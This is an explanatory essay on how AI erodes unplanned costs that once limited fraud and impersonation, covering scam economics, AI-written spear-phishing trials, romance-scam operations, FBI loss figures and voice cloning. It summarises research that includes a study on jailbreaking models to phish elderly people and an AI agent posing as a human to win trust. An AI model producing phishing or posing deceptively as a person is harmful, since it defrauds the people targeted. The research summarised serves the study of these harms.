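# How AI removes the unplanned costs and difficulties that protected people and institutions

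## How a cost that nobody designed can protect people

Incidental friction is a cost, an effort or a skill requirement that prevents harm although nobody intended it to. Deceiving a stranger by letter used to take hours. Drafting a legal claim took training, or the money to hire someone who had it, and piecing together a private person's past took days of searching paper files. These obstacles limited the number of frauds, lawsuits and intrusions into privacy. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work in seconds and for very little money. How much protection has been lost as a result differs from one barrier to the next.

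A deliberate control, by contrast, is a barrier that somebody set up to prevent harm, such as a lock, a law or an identity check. A music shop can have both kinds of protection. The owner locks the violins in a cabinet but leaves the pianos near the door, because a piano weighs over 200 kilograms and is too heavy for a thief to carry away. The manufacturer did not make it heavy to stop thieves. If a cheap machine let one person roll a piano away, the pianos would be unprotected, and the owner might not realise this until one was stolen.

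An "incidental" friction is one that nobody designed, but it can still matter a great deal. Heiss (2026), in the conference talk *Friction Worth Keeping*, instead uses the word for friction that is merely frustrating and contrasts it with the formative kind through which people learn. Incidental friction is also sometimes hard to distinguish from deliberate control. Modern states run on procedures that are hard to use, "often deliberately so", as the policy writer Sam Freedman (2026) puts it in *Drowning in slop*, because the difficulty helps to ration demand.

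### Costs that stand in for law

*Structural Rights in Privacy*, by the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007), explains how unplanned costs can serve the same function as legal rights. Surden starts from Lawrence Lessig's observation that four things regulate behaviour: laws, markets, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world, which Surden calls structure. All four work by making some conduct more costly. A fence is an explicit structural constraint, because someone built it to keep people out. A latent structural constraint limits conduct only as a by-product of the state of technology. For example, passers-by cannot see into a closed bag, so nobody has needed a law against looking.

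His most detailed example is court records, which are public and often contain social security numbers and financial details. When the records existed only on paper, anyone who wanted those details had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages. A determined person could do this, but nobody could do it casually or to everyone, so most of the information stayed private until courts put searchable documents online.

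Surden explains why this resembles a right by borrowing a definition from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, for whom a person holds a negative legal right when other people have a duty to refrain from something. If a high cost makes other people refrain just as reliably, the person has much the same protection without a statute. Surden offers the comparison as a thought experiment for lawmakers, who can ask what law they would have wanted if the cost had not existed. He leaves open whether a given interest deserves protection, and he has to, because the same logic gives a landlord whose tenants cannot afford to sue a "structural right" not to be sued.

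People rarely notice protections like these while they work. Legislators rarely debate conduct that is too expensive or difficult for anyone to engage in, so the absence of a law is weak evidence that they meant to leave an interest unprotected. Often the interest has already eroded by the time the public discusses it. According to Surden, people who ask for a new law after the cost has fallen can argue that it continues a protection they already had.

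Latent constraints also block harmless conduct along with harmful conduct. The trouble of searching paper files stopped historians as well as identity thieves. Laws have this fault too (a limit of 65 miles per hour forbids some safe driving at 67), but lawmakers can redraft a law. When technology removes a latent constraint, both kinds of conduct become possible, and Surden recommends a principle of least constraint, under which the law restricts only the conduct known to be harmful. The new law may be weaker than the constraint it replaces, because it only threatens a penalty afterwards, while a large enough practical difficulty stops most people from starting.

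That strength is also why the loss can be abrupt. Surden describes both slow erosion and a sudden drop, and the two are consistent because the cost and the conduct it deters can change at different speeds. The cost may fall a little every year with no visible effect until it is less than the conduct is worth, and then the conduct can spread quickly.

### When an attempt pays

Surden takes from the economist Gary Becker the rule that people break a law when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. The expected cost of punishment is the chance of detection, times the chance of conviction, times the penalty. Add the cost of making the attempt in the first place, and the condition for an attempt is:

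*p* × *G* > *C* + *E*

Here *p* is the success rate, *G* the gain from a success, *C* the cost of one attempt and *E* the expected penalty per attempt. The two sides are equal when *p* is (*C* + *E*) / *G*, which is the break-even point.

Take an invented fraud that brings in $2,000 when it works and works on 0.5% of targets. Each target is then worth $10 on average. Ignore the penalty for now. If the fraudster must put $20 of labour into each target, every attempt loses $10, and the fraud would need a success rate of 1% to break even. If software cuts the cost to $0.20, the break-even point drops to 0.01%, or one victim in 10,000. A campaign against 100,000 people would once have cost $2 million to take in $1 million. Now it costs $20,000 for the same takings. The victims are no more gullible than they were. A fall from $20 to $11, on the other hand, would have made no difference, which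 is why a barrier can look sound until shortly before it fails. (Real fraudsters differ in their costs and skill, so the change would be less of a cliff than in the example.)

The smallest prize worth pursuing also shrinks. An attacker who succeeds 0.5% of the time needs a prize of $4,000 to break even when each attempt costs $20, but only $40 when each attempt costs $0.20. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, the security researcher Cormac Herley argued that attacks requiring effort for each user reach only a tiny fraction of users, because few people have enough to justify the effort. That effort protected many people of modest means from tailored fraud.

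If one attempt in 10,000 ends in a conviction that costs the fraudster the equivalent of $50,000, the expected penalty adds $5 to the cost of each attempt. When labour cost $20 per attempt, the penalty made up a fifth of the total. With labour at $0.20, it makes up nearly all of the total, but $5.20 is still too little to stop a fraud worth $10 per target. Doubling the odds of conviction would stop it by raising the total to $10.20. The same police work can therefore become more important after labour costs fall, and also visibly inadequate for the first time.

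There is some reason to think that costs did protect people in this way. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) try to explain why most internet users seem to come through each year unharmed, although nearly everyone has some weak point in their security. They argue that an attacker who works on a mass scale has to profit on average, and many attacks that succeed in a particular case are not profitable on average. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the dogs' names of a million users costs far more than the information is worth.

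The inequality fits people who attack for money and have some idea of their odds, but it fits people who act out of spite less well. The success rate, *p*, also changes as the cost falls. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), a paper on synthetic media, lists the collapse in production costs as one of seven ways generative AI changes deception, and notes that attackers can now retry until a fake looks right for its audience. That would raise *p*, but people who see many fakes may grow more suspicious, which would lower it.

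### Deterring, sorting and limiting volume

Deterrence is only one of the ways friction can protect people. It depends on how much money or effort an attempt takes compared with the gain, and it matters most when the person targeted wants no contact at all.

Employers, editors and professors want to hear from strangers, and the effort of writing helps them tell serious senders from unserious ones. For this purpose, the amount of effort matters less than how much it differs between senders. Economists have written extensively about costly signals, which are actions that show quality or commitment because they are harder for people who lack them. A student who knows a professor's work can write a well-aimed email in half an hour, while one who doesn't might need a day. If AI lets both write it in a minute, the professor can no longer use the email to tell them apart, even if the number of emails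 stays the same.

Limiting the total volume of submissions is a separate form of protection. The volume matters relative to how much the recipient can handle, which depends on how long it takes to judge each submission. Even if every claim is honest and well founded, a small claims office can receive more than it can process.

Before printing, the scarcity of books served as a filter. According to an essay published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, a scribe might spend a full year on a single copy, so a book's existence showed that somebody had thought it worth that much work. The filter was poor, because it selected for wealth and Latin as well as for merit. After printing made books plentiful, readers complained for generations that there were too many. Scholarly journals, in which an editor decided what to publish, appeared only in 1665, some two centuries after Gutenberg, which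 suggests that institutions may be slow to adapt when such a filter disappears.

The same friction may serve several purposes, and people may never have agreed on what they are. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses the US Federal Communications Commission, which received millions of automated comments on its net neutrality rules in 2017. The automation was mainly a logistical burden if public comments exist to give the agency information and arguments. But if a comment is also evidence that a citizen cared enough to write one, automation destroyed that evidence, and faster processing cannot restore it. While writing a comment took effort, nobody had to choose between these views. The paper also points out that effort can be valuable for reasons that have little to do with keeping anyone out. For example, a judge who must write down reasons may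 think harder about the case.

### Small inconveniences, and the people they exclude

In the inequality, cost means money, but people also respond strongly to mere annoyance. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz ranks activities on a scale that combines legal status with practical difficulty.

| Level | What a person who wants to do it meets |
|---|---|
| 0 | It happens by default, or somebody requires or heavily subsidises it |
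| 1 | It is legal, advertised everywhere and almost effortless |
| 2 | It is available and mostly safe, but annoying |
| 3 | It is illegal or tricky, with some risk of legal trouble or lost status |
| 4 | It is illegal, and the authorities actively try to stop it (murder) |
| 5 | Governments go to extreme lengths to stop it (terrorism, nuclear weapons) |
| 6 | It is physically impossible (perpetual motion) |

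Mowshowitz argues that the step from level 2 to level 1 matters much more than it appears to. His main example is American sports gambling, where participation rose dramatically once people no longer had to seek it out and could bet through an app on their phones. He says current AI mostly moves level 2 activities to level 1, or makes them so easy that they are effectively level 0. Another of his examples is filing a lawsuit, which has always been legal but is expensive and tiresome enough that most people with a grievance don't do it. Defendants can use AI too, but he expects that to offset only part of the change. He thinks more capable systems may later make activities at levels 3 to 5 easy as well.

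The scale is a way of thinking and doesn't specify how far apart two levels are. The essay relies on examples. It adds to the inequality the observation that an activity can change in kind when it becomes easy, because habits and institutions developed on the assumption that few people would bother. Mowshowitz's first principle is still that less friction is better by default and that exceptions need a reason.

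Some frictions protected institutions by shutting people out. In *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) accept that many systems relied on the difficulty of writing to limit volume, and that recipients now cannot keep up. But the difficulty fell mainly on people without money, since the wealthy could always hire someone to polish a job application or a letter to a legislator, and well-funded scientists could pay for help with their English. Schneier and Sanders therefore welcome AI that helps a citizen describe their own experience to a representative, but object to the fraud of a lobbyist using it to invent a hundred citizens, which makes real citizens harder to hear. William Gao's *Friction Is a Feature*, a companion piece to an interview with Schneier, makes a similar point about language barriers, which keep people from public debate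 and government services and which machine translation lowers.

This makes the losses harder to count. Applications or complaints may rise because a filter has failed or because people with good claims can finally make them, and it is impossible to know which from the total alone.

### Fifty cases and how to judge them

In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has compiled evidence on 50 kinds of interaction that AI has made nearly free for the sender. He sorts them into seven groups: communication and outreach, professional and business services, civic participation, education, creative competitions, online platforms and marketplaces, and trust and safety. The interactions include cold emails, cover letters, patent applications, insurance claims, peer reviews and fake reports on whistleblower lines.

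Within each kind, Narayanan ranks the items and gives them one to three stars. An item gets three stars if it has a named institution and a checkable number from a primary source or something close to one, two if it has solid corroboration, and one if it is thin, dated or second-hand. A warning sign marks claims that are contested, unverified or made by an interested party. The evidence runs to August 2026, and Narayanan notes which kinds have only older evidence. In the entry on cold emails, for example, the top item is a finding that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025, which academic research supports. A blog post near the bottom puts the cost of a sales email at a tenth of a cent if AI writes it and $15 if a human does. Narayanan could not trace any of the post's figures to a primary source, and advises using the ratio only as an illustration.

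The stars are given for importance and persuasiveness together, so they do not measure reliability alone. Narayanan set out to collect examples of one pattern, so the list cannot show how often the pattern fails to appear. The list also deals almost entirely with things that people submit or send to somebody. It leaves out surveillance, software attacks and laboratory work, where friction served mainly as a deterrent.

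Even a three-star item may settle less than it seems to. For example, AI writes half of all spam, which shows that spammers have adopted it but not whether anyone lost more money. Surden closes with three questions for lawmakers: which cost a technology reduces, what unwanted conduct that cost was restraining, and what else could restrain it while leaving the good uses alone. He meant lawmakers to ask these questions before a technology spreads. His test case was radio tags on consumer goods, which he assumed, for illustration, would become nearly universal and readable through a closed briefcase. This kind of reasoning identifies exposed interests, but finding out whether they were harmed takes evidence, some of which now exists for AI. There are four things to establish for any given barrier.

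- **Did the barrier protect anyone?** Harm may have been rare for another reason, such as a lack of motive or a working deliberate control.
- **Did AI lower it?** This calls for a comparison of cost, time or skill with and without AI, and with the tools people had before. The flood of comments at the Federal Communications Commission came from simple scripts, five years before ChatGPT.
- **Did harm follow?** More messages or more claims are not harm in themselves, and a rise that coincides with the spread of AI may have other causes.
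- **Which bottleneck remains?** The remaining bottleneck is the step in a harmful activity that stays costly after AI has made the others cheap.

The last of these can decide the outcome alone. In the invented fraud, where each target is worth $10, suppose that the original $20 consisted of $12 for writing the messages and $8 for finding working addresses and getting past spam filters. If AI makes the writing free, the cost falls to $8 and the fraud becomes profitable. If the writing had cost $8 and the other work $12, the fraudster would still lose money on every attempt.

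## The labour and language skills that scams required

Sending a mass email cost almost nothing long before AI, but in many scams most of the labour came later, when people replied. In the "Nigerian" fraud, for example, a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune and then asks for one fee after another. Most people who write back never pay, but they all take up the scammer's time. Herley (2012) modelled this problem in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* to explain why the scammers told such unbelievable stories.

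### Why a scammer may want fewer replies

Herley divides people into viable targets, who will pay if a scammer works on them, and everyone else. Call the viable share of the population *d*, the net gain from a viable target *G*, and the cost of working on someone who never pays *C*. Working on everybody is profitable only if:

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in 99 times the cost of a failure. (This is the same break-even point as before, except that Herley has already subtracted the cost of the attempt from the gain.) For the Nigerian fraud he guesses that perhaps one person in 10,000 or 100,000 is viable, so the scammer has to be choosy, with little to go on. Casting the net wider reaches more of the viable people but wastes time on many more of the others. If the scammer works on a share *t* of the viable people and a share *f* of the rest, the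 expected profit per head of population is:

*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*

A scammer should pursue more people until finding one more viable person costs as much in wasted conversations as that person brings in. On a graph of *t* against *f*, the curve's slope at this point is (1 − *d*)/*d* × *C*/*G*. This slope gets steeper as viable people become rarer or conversations become more expensive, and a steep slope means that the scammer should pursue only people who are almost certain to be viable.

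In Herley's example, a scammer who compares a random viable person (one who would pay) with a random non-viable one can tell which is which 90% of the time, and a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure. If 10% of people are viable, it is profitable to pursue 82% of those viable people. If only 1% are viable, that falls to 34%. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24, because the scammer also gives up on most of those who remain.

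The wording of the first email affects who replies. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. Anyone who has heard of the scam deletes the message, so the few who answer are unusually likely to pay. A more plausible email would attract more replies, including more from people who would pay, but Herley argues that it would earn less because the scammer would spend too long on people who back out at the end.

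The same formula gives the effect of cheaper conversation. In the case where 1% of people are viable, if software cuts *C* to an eleventh and the gain stays the same, the slope falls from 11 to 1. It then pays to pursue 82% of the viable people instead of 34%. The scammer gets 2.4 times as many victims and talks to about 19% of the population instead of 1.6%, for roughly the same total spending. As *C* approaches zero, the scammer has no reason to put anybody off, and a far-fetched story becomes a handicap. If the model is right, cheaper conversation should lead to more believable opening stories and to victims who used to be too sceptical or too poor to be worth pursuing.

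Two further protections in the model depend on labour being expensive. Scammers learn to recognise good targets only from experience, which might take hundreds of victims, and every failed attempt costs them money. Herley also suggests sending scammers plausible targets who never pay, as hobbyists known as scam-baiters already do. This wastes scammers' time, so it works only while that time has value.

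Herley had no accounts from real scammers, and the model depends on the assumption that they have found the most profitable strategy by trial and error. The model explains the odd emails well, but those emails are also most of the evidence for it.

### Emails written for one recipient

Spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes to one person using facts about them, used to require research as well as writing. To test whether AI can do both, researchers have sent people such emails and counted how many clicked on the link.

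In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written by OpenAI's GPT did better than ordinary phishing but worse than emails that people had designed with a set of psychological rules. By the end of 2024 that gap seemed to have closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reported that AI emails produced without human help performed as well as those of human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) published the journal version of this experiment as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" in exchange for a $5 gift card or donation. An AI agent searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, which was accurate in 88% of cases, and a language model then wrote the email.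 The participants had told the researchers their affiliation and field of work, which made them easier to find.

In a much larger trial, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Given only an email address, their software searched the web, and small language models on the researchers' own hardware then summarised the results, picked a plausible sender and wrote the message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. Other staff received a generic email written by either a person or GPT-4o.

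Older people are a common target of fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. One email offered a free coffee at a charity event.

| Trial | People | Clicked a generic email | Clicked an AI-written email | Clicked a human expert's email |
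|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | not tested | 11% | not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.7–4.1% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The rates differ so much between trials that they can only be meaningfully compared within a row. People who have signed up for marketing emails have a reason to click on one, while the German staff knew a phishing exercise was coming. The older volunteers also knew they were in a study about email. Their 11% rate has no human-written comparison, so it shows only that AI emails fool some of them.

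The tie at 54% is weak evidence that AI had caught up with experts. The trial split 101 people into four groups of about 25, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. In the German trial, the human expert did far better than the AI. But Czybik and colleagues deliberately used small models that a cautious criminal could run in private, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in an informal test. Heiding and colleagues used models from 2024, so current systems would probably do better in either trial.

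Czybik and colleagues report that personalising the emails almost tripled the click rate. Some of this increase may come from differences between the recipients, because only people with information about them online could get a personalised email, and most of the generic emails went to people without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to several groups of people who did have public information, about 600 in total. Between 3.3% and 7.6% of each group clicked, or about 6% on average. Among similar people, then, personalisation appears to have come closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it.

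More information did not always help. The people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest, apparently because the models wrote vaguer emails when they had more material. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. Each additional layer of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project, raised by 28% the odds that a participant said they would click. Details that were wrong or didn't suit the way the workplace communicates made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers measure how plausible the emails seemed and may not match what they would do at work.

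The change in cost is much larger than any change in click rates. The German system produced emails for about $0.03 each, or $0.30 per click. Seven minutes of a person's time, at an assumed $20 an hour, costs $2.33 per email, or nearly $10 per click even at the expert's higher click rate. The AI emails were clicked less than half as often, but each click cost about one-thirtieth as much.

Cost may also have deterred people from phishing. Heiding and colleagues cite a 2016 simulation in which phishing was so unprofitable that only people strongly drawn to risk would take it up. They estimate that AI makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. But researchers did not ask anyone for a password or payment in any of these trials, so it is still an assumption that clicks would lead to losses.

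### Conversations that last for weeks

Romance-baiting scams rely even more on labour. A scammer befriends someone online, builds trust over weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations. Most were trafficking survivors whom criminal syndicates had held in compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust. Nearly all of that work is typing, and much of it follows a script.

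The workers choose their targets much as Herley's model predicts. In the first few conversations they have to find out a person's job, city, family background and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. If the conversations took no labour, the team would have much less reason to drop anyone.

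To find out whether AI could build the trust that scams depend on, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed that both were human, but one was a software agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent wrote short messages, waited before answering and made small typing mistakes. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages.

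The experiment was small, and the gap in compliance amounts to about six people. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training who chatted as part of their ordinary work and lacked a real scammer's experience and desperation. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps. Still, it seems clear that a language model from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week without most people realising.

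Scammers had already adopted AI, but mainly to help human operators. All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. None described a system that built trust without human operators. The main reason they gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

Labour costs protect people less when the labour is forced. Syndicates that control their workers through debt and violence already paid little to have them talk to victims. The FBI says such syndicates run most cryptocurrency investment scams, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). AI would save these syndicates a modest amount and let them operate without a building that police can raid. Labour costs should fall furthest for people who could never have run a compound. AI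 prices were also falling when the interviews ended in 2025, so the insiders' comparison may no longer hold.

AI might also persuade people better than a human scammer could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the fundraisers gave 6.6p more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either.

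The donation result is probably a better guide to fraud than the many experiments on opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between how far AI moved people's attitudes and how far it moved them to act. Still, donating part of a small bonus to a well-known charity is very different from handing over savings to a stranger.

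The experiments on opinions help explain the AI's advantage. In arguments about British policy, AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, some of them world champions. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A scam bot that poses as a human has to work within similar limits, as Gressel's agent did, so it may lose much of this advantage. It would still be as persuasive as a very skilled human at a fraction of the cost. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied.

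### Awkward wording and small languages

For years, odd phrasing and spelling mistakes helped people recognise scams. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by the security company Barracuda, reports that malicious emails written by AI are more formal and contain fewer grammatical errors than those written by people. Language mistakes are therefore becoming a less useful warning sign, especially against scammers writing in a language that isn't their first.

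It is harder to say how much the need for language skills protected people. In the German trial, GPT-4o's generic email got no more clicks than the human-written one. But the human email came from the university's own training material and had no clumsy wording to fix. The two emails also used different stories, a survey and a password reset. The comparison suggests that extra polish adds little to a competent email, but it doesn't test the effect of making a clumsy email fluent. And if Herley is right that some scammers wrote unconvincing emails on purpose, scam emails may be improving partly because answering the people who reply now takes less work.

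Language also kept foreign scammers out of whole countries. A gang has to pay for language skills before it can approach anyone, whereas the costs in the earlier examples were per target. A hypothetical scam might earn five cents a year per speaker of a language and need $50,000 worth of native speakers to run. In a language with 80 million speakers, it brings in $4 million. In one with 400,000 speakers, roughly as many as Icelandic has, it brings in $20,000 and isn't worth starting. If translation software cuts the $50,000 to $5,000, the scam becomes profitable in the smaller language too.

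Small populations also make it hard for a scammer to learn. If one person in 10,000 is a viable target, a country of 400,000 has only 40 of them, too few to learn from if it takes hundreds of victims to become good at choosing them. With AI translation, a gang can learn to scam in English and apply the lessons elsewhere.

The insiders confirm that translation is now routine, but the languages they named (Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian) all have tens of millions of speakers. Most recipients in Barracuda's data were in countries where English is widely spoken. Neither source shows whether small languages still protect their speakers from scams. A direct test would compare fraud losses in countries such as Finland, Iceland or Japan before and after fluent AI translation became available, using English-speaking countries as a baseline. It would have to allow for older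 translation software, which had already lowered the language barrier somewhat.

Fluency also doesn't give a foreign scammer local knowledge. The workers in Francia's survey became suspicious when a message arrived through the wrong channel or contained an error about their job, and perfect grammar would not prevent either mistake.

### Spam, business fraud and national losses

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda found that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025. They calibrated AI-text detectors on emails from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written, and then ran the detectors on malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. Channel Insider reported that the same study found an AI share of only 14% in business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee for a payment. *AI Now Powers Over Half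 of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes the lead author as saying that attackers mainly use AI to write better emails and have not changed their strategies.

AI was therefore used most in the attacks that the need for labour had done least to prevent. Herley treats spam as an attack that already costs practically nothing, so AI could hardly have made it much cheaper. Spammers seem to use AI to produce many versions of a message, which helps them get past filters and see which wording works. A single success in business email compromise can bring in so much money that an hour of writing was never an obstacle. The break-even point implies that AI should matter most for scams between these extremes, where each victim takes a lot of attention and yields a moderate sum. Many of those scams take place on messaging apps, which a study of email doesn't cover.

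National statistics cover losses of every kind but give little information about their causes. Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to PPC Land. Complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, so most of the increase came from additional cases and the rest from larger losses per case. Investment fraud caused the largest losses, at $8.6 billion, followed by business email compromise at $3 billion and fake technical support at $2.1 billion, according to FBI figures. Romance scams accounted for $929 million. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, about 60% more than in 2024, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

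The 2025 report also has a section on AI for the first time. It counts 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* explains that the section includes any complaint that refers to AI, and the FBI says the real number could be higher. The undercount could be large, because someone who has exchanged messages with a fraudster for a month usually can't tell whether software wrote them. But some complaints may mention AI for other reasons, for example because a fake investment scheme claimed to trade with it.

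Even if the $893 million is accurate and none of these losses would have happened without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase over 2024. AI's share could be much larger if it played a part in many of the other cases, but the totals are not enough to tell. Complaints have been growing since the center opened in 2000, so a further rise after the arrival of ChatGPT is not by itself evidence that AI had an effect. Cryptocurrency, better reporting and the growth of the scam compounds could all have contributed.

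### Closing the deal and moving the money

Several other parts of a scam were already cheap. Gressel's insiders said that an identity for a social media profile cost $70 to $100 and that a copy of an investment website with its source code cost a little over $200.

The German university's commercial spam filter flagged just one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. Language models could make better filters. In tests by Heiding and colleagues on 381 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified phishing with 97.25% accuracy and raised no false alarms. But attackers can use the same models to check their emails before sending them.

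Taking the money still requires people. Once a victim trusts the scammer, the worker who built that trust hands the conversation to a senior specialist, who shows the victim fake profits, pushes for larger deposits and invents fees when the victim tries to withdraw. The insiders said this stage was too important to leave to a machine, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. If AI produced ten times as many trusting victims, the syndicate would need many more specialists or would have to pursue only the richest victims. Victims' total losses would then grow more slowly than the number of conversations.

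The proceeds also have to reach the criminals. Herley points out that thieves can steal passwords by the million, but emptying the accounts means recruiting and managing "mules", people who receive stolen money and pass it on. If a criminal has a password but cannot make an irreversible transfer, the attack fails. A language model could write the advertisements that recruit mules, but the criminals would still need the mules' bank accounts.

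Cryptocurrency had weakened this protection before AI could hold a conversation. In a fake investment scheme, the victim buys the currency and willingly sends it to the scammer, who doesn't need to break into an account. Help Net Security reports that investment scams involving cryptocurrency took $7.2 billion in 2025, about five-sixths of all investment losses the FBI recorded. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through accounts linked to scams in four years, and that authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators.

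Most victims still have to move their savings out of an ordinary bank, which can delay or refuse the payment. A retired doctor of 85 who clicked on an email from Heiding and Lermen told them that he had recently nearly lost money in a real phishing scam, but that his bank had declined the transaction.

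## Voices and faces that were hard to fake

Anyone can send an email in someone else's name. People who received a strange request for money could phone the supposed sender, and they trusted the answer because they knew the voice. This check mattered most for large payments. An employee could stop a business email compromise fraud by insisting on hearing the request from the boss.

### Why recognition worked

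People differ in pitch, accent, rhythm and resonance, and their acquaintances learn to recognize the combination without trying. This made the voice a security measure that nobody had designed. The ability to recognize voices is partly innate. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* that newborn babies already prefer their mother's voice.

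An impostor needed unusual talent. A few gifted mimics can imitate a famous politician, but a criminal who wanted to sound like a particular finance director had to find such a mimic, supply recordings to practise from and trust them to keep quiet. Live conversation was harder still, because a caller had to answer unexpected questions at once in the right voice, whereas a forger can redo a signature until it looks right. Faces were even harder to fake, because talent could not give a mimic another person's face.

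The company was safe mainly because hardly anyone could do the impersonation at any price. A payment of several million dollars would have covered a good mimic's fee many times over.

### What an imitation takes now

Voice cloning lets people imitate a voice without a talent for mimicry. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the usual design, in which one neural network reduces a sample of speech to a numerical description of the voice and another generates new speech to match. The second network can work from typed text or from a recording of someone else talking.

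Estimates differ on how much speech is needed to clone a voice. In AARP's *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible*, the head of the security company Pindrop says that cloning a voice for a scam took 20 hours of recordings eight years ago and takes three seconds now. The technology site Notebookcheck says that a few seconds give a recognisably similar voice, but one that stays convincing through a whole phone call takes roughly ten to sixty seconds of clean speech, an amount many people have posted online.

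Voice cloning is also cheap. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. According to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), a magician made the recording for $150 using ElevenLabs, a service that offers cloning from $5 a month.

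Live imitation matters because a recorded message can't answer questions. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, the computer scientist Lyu (2025) judged that fake faces were already good enough to fool most people on a low-resolution video call. He also wrote that voice cloning had crossed the "indistinguishable threshold". He expected scammers to move from prepared clips to synthetic participants that react in real time.

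### What listeners can still hear

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people, using two recordings of each. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was that person's clone, the typical listener said it was the same person 83% of the time. With two real clips of one person, the figure was 100%. With real clips of two different people matched for similar voices, it was 11%.

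Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, gave the cloning software more speech to copy, about four minutes from each of 40 people. Their British listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real recordings to be human, a difference small enough to be chance. In a second experiment, the figures were 70% and 72%. Listeners judged only about 40% of the AI voices that did not copy a particular person to be human.

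The extra audio may explain why Lavan's clones did better than Barrington's, but the two teams also prepared their clips differently. Lavan and colleagues regenerated any clone with an obvious fault and edited breaths, clicks and hesitations out of all the clips, real and cloned. A criminal preparing a voicemail could be just as selective, but couldn't discard a bad sentence during a live call.

Newer results do not show that people have clearly become worse at hearing fakes. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that 172 young adults classified 54% of voices correctly. However, the researchers reused Lavan's voice clones from 2024, so the experiment doesn't test later software. How confident the listeners felt about a voice did not predict whether they were right.

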